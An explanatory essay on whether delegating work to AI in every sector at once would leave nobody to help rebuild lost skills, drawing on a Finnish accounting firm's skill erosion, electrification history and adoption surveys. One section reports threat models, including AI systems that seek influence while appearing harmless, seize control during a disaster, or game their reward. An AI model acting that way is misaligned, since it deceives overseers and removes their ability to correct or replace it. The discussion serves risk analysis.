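# Delegating work to AI in every sector at once, and what would be left to rebuild from

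## What it means to take work back from AI, and what recoveries draw on

Delegating work to artificial intelligence (AI) means handing a task to an AI system so that people no longer routinely do it themselves. Taking work back means that people resume the task because the system has stopped working, because somebody has withdrawn it, or because they no longer trust it. Firms and countries that lost a skill have often rebuilt it with help from others who still had it. It is disputed whether that help would be available if most sectors of an economy delegated their work to AI within the same few years.

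An accounting firm in Finland went through a small version of the problem. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees and revenues of about €130 million a year, and one of its units kept the books of outside clients. Part of that work was fixed asset management, which means recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. The job is awkward in Finland because a company may write an asset down at one pace in its accounts and at another on its tax return. If an accountant doesn't record the differences as they build up over the years, the books won't match and the cause will be hard to find. The tax rules offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing.

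In 2008 AccComp bought specialised software for the task. The accountants entered an asset's cost and how it would depreciate, and the program calculated the rest, kept up with changes in the law and printed a report in the format of the official tax form. It rarely made mistakes, and the accountants stopped checking its figures. One recalled pasting its suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. Management saw some of the danger and made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and briefing the others. It only encouraged the rest to attend such courses, and never assessed what they knew.

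In 2015, managers who wanted a single accounting platform for the whole firm switched the program off. Its replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had been unable to say beforehand which features the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The colleague who had kept up the expertise disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences to the assets, which the old program had always done automatically.

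### Whom the firm could ask

The accountants started with the old program, which still opened offline. They used it to look up the past accounts of long-standing clients, and they copied its report forms into spreadsheets to reverse-engineer its logic. That settled the simpler cases. They also read the software's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. Management ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, where attendance was now compulsory. For the hardest cases, AccComp hired consultants from the company that had made the software, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without them. The accountants wrote their own manuals along the way. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly rising, and the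 firm then began automating some of the repetitive steps again.

All of this comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. The researchers arrived in late 2016, after the switch, and reconstructed the earlier years from memory and documents. They did not test anyone's ability. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper on the same firm by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), describes it as an IT service company that had used the software for over a decade, while the later paper gives seven years. Both papers report the same sequence of events.

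A larger reservation is that the software seems to have followed programmed rules. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call it "cognitive automation", a term they use for both rule-based and machine-learning systems. The difference matters for recovery because the accountants could rebuild part of the program's reasoning from its forms and manual, while users of a system that has learned its behaviour from data have much less to copy out.

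*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. By that standard AccComp delegated badly, since its accountants stayed legally responsible for reports they no longer understood. For the question of rebuilding, it is enough to ask who still does the work routinely.

Deskilling is the loss of a person's or an organisation's ability to do a task after they stop practising it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues prefer "skill erosion" because "deskilling" has an older meaning, the deliberate shifting of work to cheaper and less skilled labour. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on keeping up human technical abilities, uses "deskilling" for the loss of proficiency in tasks that people have delegated to AI, which is the sense that matters here. Accountants at AccComp lacked skills for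 different reasons. One had known the manual method and forgotten it. Another had never done the work without the software, so she had no skill to lose and needed teaching from the start. The firm as a whole also lost expertise when its only up-to-date specialist resigned.

### Reservoirs, and what people draw from them

AccComp's loss had not reached the colleagues, the consultants or the Chamber of Commerce teachers. A reservoir is the people, tools and surplus output that others can draw on to rebuild, in a sector or country that a loss did not reach. An intact sector is an industry or public service that can still do its work without the thing that failed, so whether a sector is intact depends on what failed. The software's maker was very helpful to a client that had merely stopped using its product, but it would have been no help if the client had stopped because the maker went bankrupt.

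A country looking for help can turn first to other sectors at home. A bank whose credit analysts have forgotten how to read a balance sheet might borrow people from auditing firms, if the auditors still know how. Ford did something similar within one industry. In June 2026 it announced that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short, according to the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Some were former Ford employees and some had worked for its suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, which notes that Ford has not said that all of them had lost their jobs to AI. Ford's statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, describes "internal promotions or new talent" working alongside newer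 staff and teaching them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Ford lost skills to AI, but better evidence of where a company looks when it wants experience quickly.

A country can also draw on skills from abroad, as western Europe drew on the United States under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme after the Second World War. How useful foreigners are depends on the skill. A welder can teach in any country with an interpreter, but an accountant from abroad would have understood depreciation and not the Finnish tax forms.

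The remaining kind of reservoir is people and records kept in reserve, such as retired practitioners, archives, manuals, and staff who keep practising by hand to preserve the skill. *Position* proposes a society-wide reserve of such people, called the Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the same matter as one company's decision about how much human skill to pay for in case AI falls short. Reserves can also form by accident. Nobody at AccComp had planned to keep seven years of worked examples, but the old accounts were still there, and so was the head of the accounting unit, who knew fixed assets thoroughly and was surprised to find that her staff did not.

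People who are relearning a skill take three things from a reservoir. They need teachers, because much of a skill is know-how that manuals convey poorly. They need tools, including documents and worked examples as well as machines. They also need surplus, output that others can spare, to live on while they relearn.

Surplus is the easiest of the three to overlook, because in a single firm it looks like an ordinary budget. One of AccComp's accountants did mainly basic bookkeeping before the switch and spent most of her time on fixed assets afterward. Her team's manager said that margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that the manual work took a lot of time. Those hours, the courses and the consultants all had to be paid for, presumably with money from the parts of the business that were running normally.

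*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows, in a model of people who check the output of automated systems, that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. Until then, however good the training, the work must go undone, go badly, or fall to someone else. At AccComp, the consultants covered it. A whole society in that position would need another source of food, power and medical care while people retrained.

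### Why a society might have to take work back

AccComp took work back because its managers wanted fewer systems. A society is unlikely to do so for that reason, but a technical failure might force it to, if its AI systems stopped or kept running but produced unusable results. *Managing the Human Fallback* distinguishes three reasons a worker must step in: the AI fails, the case is outside its domain, or the AI is unavailable. The distinction is useful because unfamiliar cases leave people with a few hard problems, while an unavailable AI leaves them with all the routine work as well.

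A government or company might also withdraw a system because it proved unsafe. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary committee later found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the case to study what remains in an institution after a system is gone. In this case, the aftermath was mostly lost trust and slow compensation. Frimpong also makes a general claim that removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, and that the organisation may then lack trained staff and practical know-how. Frimpong's source for this shortage is the 2018 paper on AccComp, so the claim does not add a second case.

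Unlike a breakdown, deliberate withdrawal requires somebody to choose it. Those in charge may have the legal right to switch a system off but be reluctant to do so because they have nothing to put in its place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, uses as its test whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not just on paper. It names independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make an interruption less disruptive. On this view, the capacity to rebuild matters even if nobody ever uses it, because without it switching the system off would be too disruptive for those in charge to choose.

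A country that rents its AI from foreign companies could also lose it through war, sanctions, a trade dispute or a supplier's decision to leave the market. Frimpong lists vendor withdrawal among the ordinary reasons AI systems are retired, along with regulation, public backlash, political trouble and second thoughts about cost. The reason for taking work back also determines which reservoirs a country can draw on. A country that has withdrawn an unsafe system at home can still hire foreign experts, while one under embargo may have to manage with its own people.

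Companies are already taking some work back from AI because the results disappointed them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive conceded that reliance on a chatbot had gone too far, the Associated Press reported. In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32 per cent said that their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and had later hired for exactly that role, according to IBTimes UK. Robert Half has an interest in such a finding, which rests on managers' recollections rather than a count of jobs. These companies rehired through the ordinary labour market, where the people they wanted were available.

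### One firm and a whole economy

AccComp's case was relatively easy. The missing skill belonged to one task in one unit, and it was common elsewhere. A director of the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that, in principle, every accountant should be able to manage depreciation. AccComp could buy what it lacked at market prices and had the income to do so. Even so, clear improvement came only in mid-2017, about two years after the switch-off, and for the first months the firm did not know anything was wrong.

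A whole economy may not be able to recover by buying help as AccComp did, because one firm's purchase depends on other firms not needing the same help at the same time. Suppose every client of the software's maker had lost the program in the same month. The consultants who repaired AccComp's accounts would have had a waiting list, and the Chamber of Commerce courses would have been full. Paying more would have moved a firm up the list, but it would not have produced more people who knew the work.

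*The enrichment paradox* (2026) mathematically models the difference between what one person forgets and what an institution loses. In the model, skill grows logistically, that is, in proportion to the skill already present until it nears a ceiling, and it decays when people leave the task to an outside provider. Growth is very slow when little skill remains, so recovery time depends heavily on ε, the baseline capacity to relearn when skill has fallen almost to nothing. With ε at 0.25, the value the paper associates with what an individual retains, recovery takes 28.0 units of time. With ε at 0.01, which represents institutional loss, it takes 77.8. The model is built so that a lower ε makes recovery slower, and its time units can't be converted into years. The paper advises keeping ε above roughly 0.10 by maintaining training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. AccComp never came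 near the bottom of that range, because the courses it needed were already running.

A country's ability to take work back from AI depends on how many sectors have delegated work, how deeply, and how close together in time. Uneven adoption would leave some sectors able to lend teachers and tools to the rest, but if adoption were even, the sectors that might have lent them could need the same help.

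## The argument that delegating everywhere at once leaves nothing to rebuild from

AccComp recovered with help from people whom its loss had not reached. No single author seems to have argued from start to finish that delegating to AI in every sector at once would leave nobody to give such help, but writers on AI risk, economic growth and the collapse of societies have each supplied parts of the argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

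1. Societies that recovered from a large loss of skill or industry drew on sectors or countries that the loss had not reached.
2. Delegation to AI will be simultaneous, which means that it will go deep in most sectors, and in most countries, within the same few years, so that none can lend skills to another.
3. A single cause can stop AI everywhere, or destroy people's trust in it everywhere.
4. Skills and teachers do not return by themselves once the AI has gone.
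5. Sectors depend on each other so closely that none of them can restart alone.

If all five are true, a society that had to take its work back from AI would have nothing to rebuild from, and it would recover very slowly or not at all.

Each premise rules out a way to recover. If AI failed in only one sector, the others could still supply food, power and money, and their own AI might do some of the missing work even if none of their people remembered how. If skills came back quickly without teachers, people would need only something to live on while they practised. If a sector could restart alone, one well-preserved industry would be enough to begin with. Rejecting a single premise can therefore weaken the conclusion a good deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same reasoning to catastrophe arguments in general, treating each step from a first failure to a permanent loss as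 a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The conclusion also has a strong form, that nothing would be left, and a weak form, that recovery would be long and difficult. The weak form is much easier to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a civilisation as recovered if it keeps or restores enough capacity for a viable future, even if it doesn't reproduce today's institutions or technologies. By that standard, a society that lost its AI and became stable but poorer than before would have recovered.

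### The argument before AI

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made a version of the argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure. Each addition takes more resources and achieves less than the last, until a shock the society could once have withstood reduces it to a simpler form. Ancient societies could collapse this way because they had no strong neighbour ready to step in. Today, a larger state is likely to absorb a failing country, or a dominant power or international lender to support it, unless its own population supplies the resources to keep it going. Tainter concluded that no nation could now collapse alone, and that the next collapse would be global.

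Tainter's neighbours are the reservoir in this argument. They can rescue any one country, and rescue fails only when all of them are in trouble together. Tainter was writing in 1988, without AI in mind, and he was explaining why states lose their complexity, a broader question than why people forget a skill. His book therefore supports the premise that rescue comes from outside, but leaves open what could disable every rescuer at around the same time.

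*Synchronous Failure* (Thomas Homer-Dixon, Brian Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes crises in which separate stresses build up in different systems, combine, and then spread along the links between them. Its examples include the financial crisis and the food price rises of 2008. It attributes the growing danger to the scale of the world economy, denser and faster connections, and the increasing sameness of institutions, practices and technologies. Sameness matters most for rebuilding, because if everyone does a job in the same way, one flaw appears everywhere and nobody nearby is doing the job differently. However, the events of 2008 are better evidence of how trouble spreads than of a world with no help left, since governments could still borrow enough to rescue their banks.

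### Why every sector would delegate

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI will put pressure on the whole of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they cannot neglect people for long. If AI does the work better, both kinds of influence weaken, and people could permanently lose their say over society without any AI system rebelling.

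Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people closely in charge of every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers face taxes and safety rules for people that hardly apply to machines. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they believe the AI is coming. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may leave people no harder tasks to move to.

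A government might respond by reserving some work for people by law, such as work in hospitals or on farms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would hold, because companies that profit from AI would spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to decisions made at the top. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) studies transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Human managers, generals and ministers would then be the slowest part of the economy. Keeping them in charge would forgo a large gain, and sooner or later somebody would hand their decisions to AI to get it. The paper suggests that this pressure may be strongest in military uses. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI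 systems to do what people intend), predicted that states that held back would quickly fall behind, economically and militarily.

These arguments from incentives predict the direction of change better than its timing. The same pressure may transform a software company in three years and a hospital in thirty, in which case the hospital's staff could still teach their skills. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI, as a general-purpose technology (one used in most sectors that prompts further inventions in them), may need a long period of reorganisation during which productivity stagnates or falls. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about who directs society while AI keeps working, and they do not set out to show that people would be unable to run a power station if the AI stopped. Their account gives more support to the claim that delegation will be widespread than to the claim that it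 will happen in every sector at once.

### A failure with no way back

Christiano came closest to stating this conclusion. He expected people to rely on AI systems more and more to run companies, police forces and government offices. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and he argued that some systems might score well in order to gain influence. They would be useful and look harmless for as long as that helped them do so. Some would occasionally fail, perhaps badly, and people would deal with the failures. But eventually, he wrote, society would reach a point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

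Christiano imagined the failure starting with a local shock during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would meet conditions unlike those in their training and go wrong. Their errors would push conditions further from what other systems were trained on, so those systems would begin to fail too, and frightened people and broken incentives would make everything worse. He found it hard to see how people without AI could withstand this unless they had already made a large effort to depend less on the machines, which he thought might be very expensive.

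In this account, the ability to recover from a disaster both limits the damage and makes the disaster less likely. While people can still recover, an AI system that seeks influence does better by cooperating with them. Once they can't, it may gain more by competing for control after a disaster.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this step in a comment on the post. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen safeguards. He compared the situation to a coup by every world leader on the same day. Society may well be unable to recover from such a coup, but it is very unlikely because the leaders would have to coordinate.

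Wei Dai, a computer engineer, offered several answers. A system might gain influence faster through a catastrophe than by following the rules, particularly if people seemed likely to take their influence back. It could seize resources during the disorder, or people might hand it more power in the hope that it would help. The systems would not need much coordination either. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without any firm agreement. Ngo replied that the answer depended on whether the systems that stood to gain could act despite opposition from the rest. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

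Ngo's later doubts matter more for rebuilding. When he reread the post about a year afterwards, he complained that it did not separate shocks people could recover from and those they couldn't. He asked whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. The criticism is fair, because Christiano asserts that a point of no return exists but gives no way of telling where it lies. Counting the sectors and skills left intact would be one way to begin. Christiano also said in the comments that he thought people would more likely than not solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

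Most of the exchange concerns AI systems with aims of their own, but the narrower worry about rebuilding does not depend on them. Ngo's point about incentives does not apply to a faulty update or an embargo, because neither has a motive. Without systems that profit from a collapse, however, there must be some other reason why AI would stop everywhere at once. The usual candidate is a common-mode failure, the failure of many systems from one shared cause, in the few foundation models (large models on which many different products run) that whole sectors may come to use. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, calls this dependence a single point of failure.

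Some countries might also escape the failure. In the same discussion Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described a possible patchwork where AI systems take over some states while others solve the alignment problem in time. In his example, the United States and China are lost, but Japan still controls its AI assistants and its robot army. He did not think such mixtures very likely, because he expected either a good outcome or a near-total loss of control. The surviving states could help the others, but Shulman says that both types of state would be automated. Japan could send a neighbour food and machinery, and working AI if the neighbour were willing to trust it again, but it might have no more welders or accountants to send than the neighbour had.

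Growiec and Prettner describe a case in which AI stops working after it has come to run a fully automated economy. The system might alter itself to collect its reward without doing its job, or it might predict a future so bad, by its own measure, that it switches itself off. Growiec and Prettner expect one system to dominate the rest, because software can be copied at no cost and small advantages in intelligence would compound, so their scenario doesn't require many systems to fail at once. People would have to rebuild with their own hands and minds, and they might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict.

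AccComp's accountants could go back to spreadsheets, which still worked. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, AI has replaced human-made machines with factories and computers that no one can operate or maintain without it, and technology has advanced beyond anyone's understanding. Remembering how to run the old machines would be little use if they had been scrapped. Growiec and Prettner write out equations for the other four ways they think AI could fail humanity, but they describe this one only in words. They leave open whether it would threaten human survival, which would depend on the state of the world when the AI stopped.

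### Skills that stay lost and sectors that wait for each other

AccComp had to work to get its skills back, and two recent models offer possible reasons why larger groups might find it harder. In *The enrichment paradox*, recovery is slowest when almost no skill is left. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers, and finds that a period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI after the price rises again. This is hysteresis, a change that outlasts its cause. A society could face both obstacles, since Lambiotte's model concerns people's willingness to give AI up and *The enrichment paradox* concerns their ability to manage without it. Both results depend on equations that make skill decay with reliance on AI, so they show only that the premise could be true.

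Lambiotte also finds that two populations with the same level of AI adoption and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how expertise is divided between users and non-users. If that holds outside the model, a survey showing that a country's accountants are still fairly competent on average would be little help in judging the country's prospects unless it also showed whether the competent ones use AI.

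The premise that no sector can restart alone has fewer defenders. Sectors do need each other. A hospital needs electricity, and a power company needs spare parts, banks and food for its engineers. *Expert Assessment* describes how an initial failure could spread quickly through a food system that relied on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics. It also notes that using AI can lead communities to lose the local knowledge that helps them withstand shocks. But these points are about how systems fail, and sectors that fail together need not wait for each other to recover. Farmers could irrigate some fields by hand while logistics were still in disorder, and even a poor harvest would provide a surplus for others. The premise is most convincing for sectors that can produce nothing without a particular input, as a hospital's scanners can't work without power.

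### Ten sectors and one shared cause

A small calculation shows why so much depends on whether one cause can reach everything. Divide an economy into ten sectors and suppose that, if its AI stopped, each would have a probability of 0.5 of being unable to resume its work. Suppose too that the sectors are independent, so that what happens in one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all ten fail to resume is then

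0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1 per cent.

Now add a 10 per cent chance of a single cause that disables all ten together. In the remaining 90 per cent of cases the sectors behave independently, as before. The chance of losing all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101, or about 10 per cent.

The shared cause makes it about a hundred times as likely that every sector fails at once, but it raises any one sector's chance of failure only from 50 to 55 per cent. People who studied one industry at a time would hardly notice the difference.

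The chance of losing everything is almost the same as the probability of the shared cause. If that probability is 1 per cent, the chance of losing everything is about 1.1 per cent. Dividing the economy into more sectors barely changes this. With twenty independent sectors, the chance of losing them all is about one in a million, but with the 10 per cent shared cause added it is still 10 per cent. A second country helps only if the same cause doesn't strike both. Two such economies with separate shared causes would both lose everything about 1 per cent of the time, but if one cause struck both, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

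The sum leaves out a great deal, some of which raises the risk. In this sum, an economy is saved if even one sector survives, but that sector may be too small to help the other nine or may have the wrong skills. A surviving tourist industry could feed and house some people, but it couldn't teach them to run a power grid. If recovery requires electricity, the chance of failure is that sector's 55 per cent. If it requires both electricity and farming, the chance rises to 77.5 per cent. Even if the failures have no shared cause, there is a 5.5 per cent chance that no more than two of the ten sectors survive.

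The calculation also omits factors that would make recovery look more likely. It treats each sector as either wholly able or wholly unable to resume, ignoring half-remembered skills, old manuals and retired staff. It also ignores time, so a sector that needs five years to relearn counts the same as one that never does. The 0.5 and the 10 per cent are invented. Somebody who thinks that delegation will be patchy would choose a much lower number for each sector, and somebody who thinks that AI suppliers will remain varied would choose a lower number for the shared cause. The two sides could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about the danger, because they dispute the premises behind the numbers.

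## The reply that AI adoption will stay uneven across sectors

The argument requires most sectors to hand their work to AI within the same few years. There is some reason to doubt that they will, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread and reached some industries long before others. If AI does the same, the sectors would not all need help at once.

### Why electricity was slow

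*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares computers with electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

The delay was mostly due to the expense of electrifying and the design of existing factories. Steam-powered factories used belts to drive their machines from long rotating shafts. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), most owners had a plant that still worked, and replacing it was not profitable. Many added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey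 building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But that meant constructing a new factory and reorganising the jobs inside it. Electricity from central power stations also had to become cheap, which happened only after about 1914.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, applies this history to AI. It separates four stages that people often confuse. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use one, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but the other stages have their own speed limits.

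Safety is one limit on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, to inform decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. As an example of what can go wrong with newer techniques, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis made by the hospital software company Epic, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying partly on doctors' own diagnoses.

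Another limit is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI developers must learn from experience in each sector separately, and sometimes in each organisation. They can't do this quickly where errors have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to be safe enough to allow the next. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that powerful AI will affect different sectors on different timescales, and that a large part of the economy is unlikely to be automated all at once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that their thesis holds even if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

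This reply is strong because it does not depend on AI remaining weak. It also suggests that if safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are most serious, the skills a society most needs to keep, such as running a hospital ward, would be among the last it delegated.

### What the surveys count

Current figures fit this account fairly well. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 17.3 per cent said yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

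The U.S. Census Bureau's figures for AI use depend heavily on how it words the survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a builder who used a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as an insurer that handles all its claims with AI. Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes in September 2025 and about 30 per cent in February 2026, but much of that increase came from the broader question. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order. The survey covers nonfarm businesses with employees, as Poleg notes, so it leaves out farms and people who work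 alone.

In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent of U.S. businesses used AI, but the rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Construction, transportation and agriculture also lag, and manufacturing is in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national data from the same survey.

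In 2017, about 4 per cent of firms in construction and retail used AI, against about 12 per cent in manufacturing, information services and health care, according to MIT Sloan. Construction and retail are still behind, but manufacturing has fallen from near the top to the lower half. Part of the reason may be that the 2017 study counted only AI used in production, while the newer question also covers office work. Either way, a sector's current rank is a poor guide to its rank in ten years.

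Other estimates of AI adoption differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) gives an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for firms with at least ten employees. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives whether their firms actively used AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) includes a survey of individuals. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably keener on new tools than most.

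| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US nonfarm businesses with employees, to 1 November 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% |
| IT-Online | OECD firms with 10 or more employees, 2025 | Any use by the firm | 20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
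| FRED Blog | US businesses, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI used for work | About 41% |
| The Tribune | Owners from the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |

None of these figures measures how much work firms have delegated to AI, since a firm can say yes to every question while its staff still do all the work.

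### Wide use and shallow use

A society loses skills as its firms hand over more of their work to AI, and the share they have handed over is still modest. The number of firms that use AI at all shows only how widely it has spread.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a supplement to the Census survey to show that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, which leaves about 8 per cent of all firms using it in four or more. Two thirds of firms that used AI used it to help people with tasks, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in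 the past three years. Even among the enthusiastic Goldman Sachs alumni, only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Counting the business functions where a firm uses AI can also understate the danger. AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, would have looked like a light user because it had handed over only one task, but it could no longer do that task itself. A better test would be whether anyone in the firm still does the work by hand, which none of these surveys covers.

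Use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, is growing fastest in large companies. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures come from *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor Fullstory, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling. If the figures are roughly right, the gap between large and small organisations grew from 5 points to 18 in a year. For AI use generally, the OECD projects that uptake among large firms could still be nearly 80 per cent higher than the average in 2030, IT-Online reports.

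### How slow adoption can speed up

AI has nevertheless spread quickly by historical standards. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, note that electricity took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households, and that the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most homes. AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. Anthropic sells AI, but other sources broadly agree that it has spread quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but stress how uneven its spread has been.

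Evans, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, calls comparisons between the spread of generative AI and that of the PC skewed, because ChatGPT is a website and nobody has to buy a thousand-dollar machine to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such comparisons also ignore how much people use the technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours. On some measures, they argue, it may have spread more slowly than the PC. By May 2026, 62 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only a quarter of those users did so every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*.

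These are good objections to the claim that AI has already changed most work, but they are less reassuring about what happens next. If AI spread fast because the computers and networks were already in place, a firm that wants to use it more deeply will not need to put up a new building, as a factory owner did in 1920. It will still have to reorganise its work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slow part. Appel and colleagues found some support for this in how businesses used Anthropic's models. Complex tasks seemed to depend on giving the model the right information, which for some firms could mean a costly overhaul of their data. But they also credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI may speed up its own diffusion by working out how to use a new technology in a new setting, as skilled workers did in the past. Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether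 AI can do the reorganising itself.

Electrification is also a less comforting precedent than it first appears. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929, gaining about 30 points in ten years after taking some twenty to gain the previous 45. David and Wright find that productivity growth was faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast. They compare this pattern to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which come up here and there. Cheap electricity was one cause, along with heavy investment in new plants and a jump in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. Devine (1983) thought the switch from steam to electricity for driving machinery was perhaps the most rapid and complete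 change in energy use.

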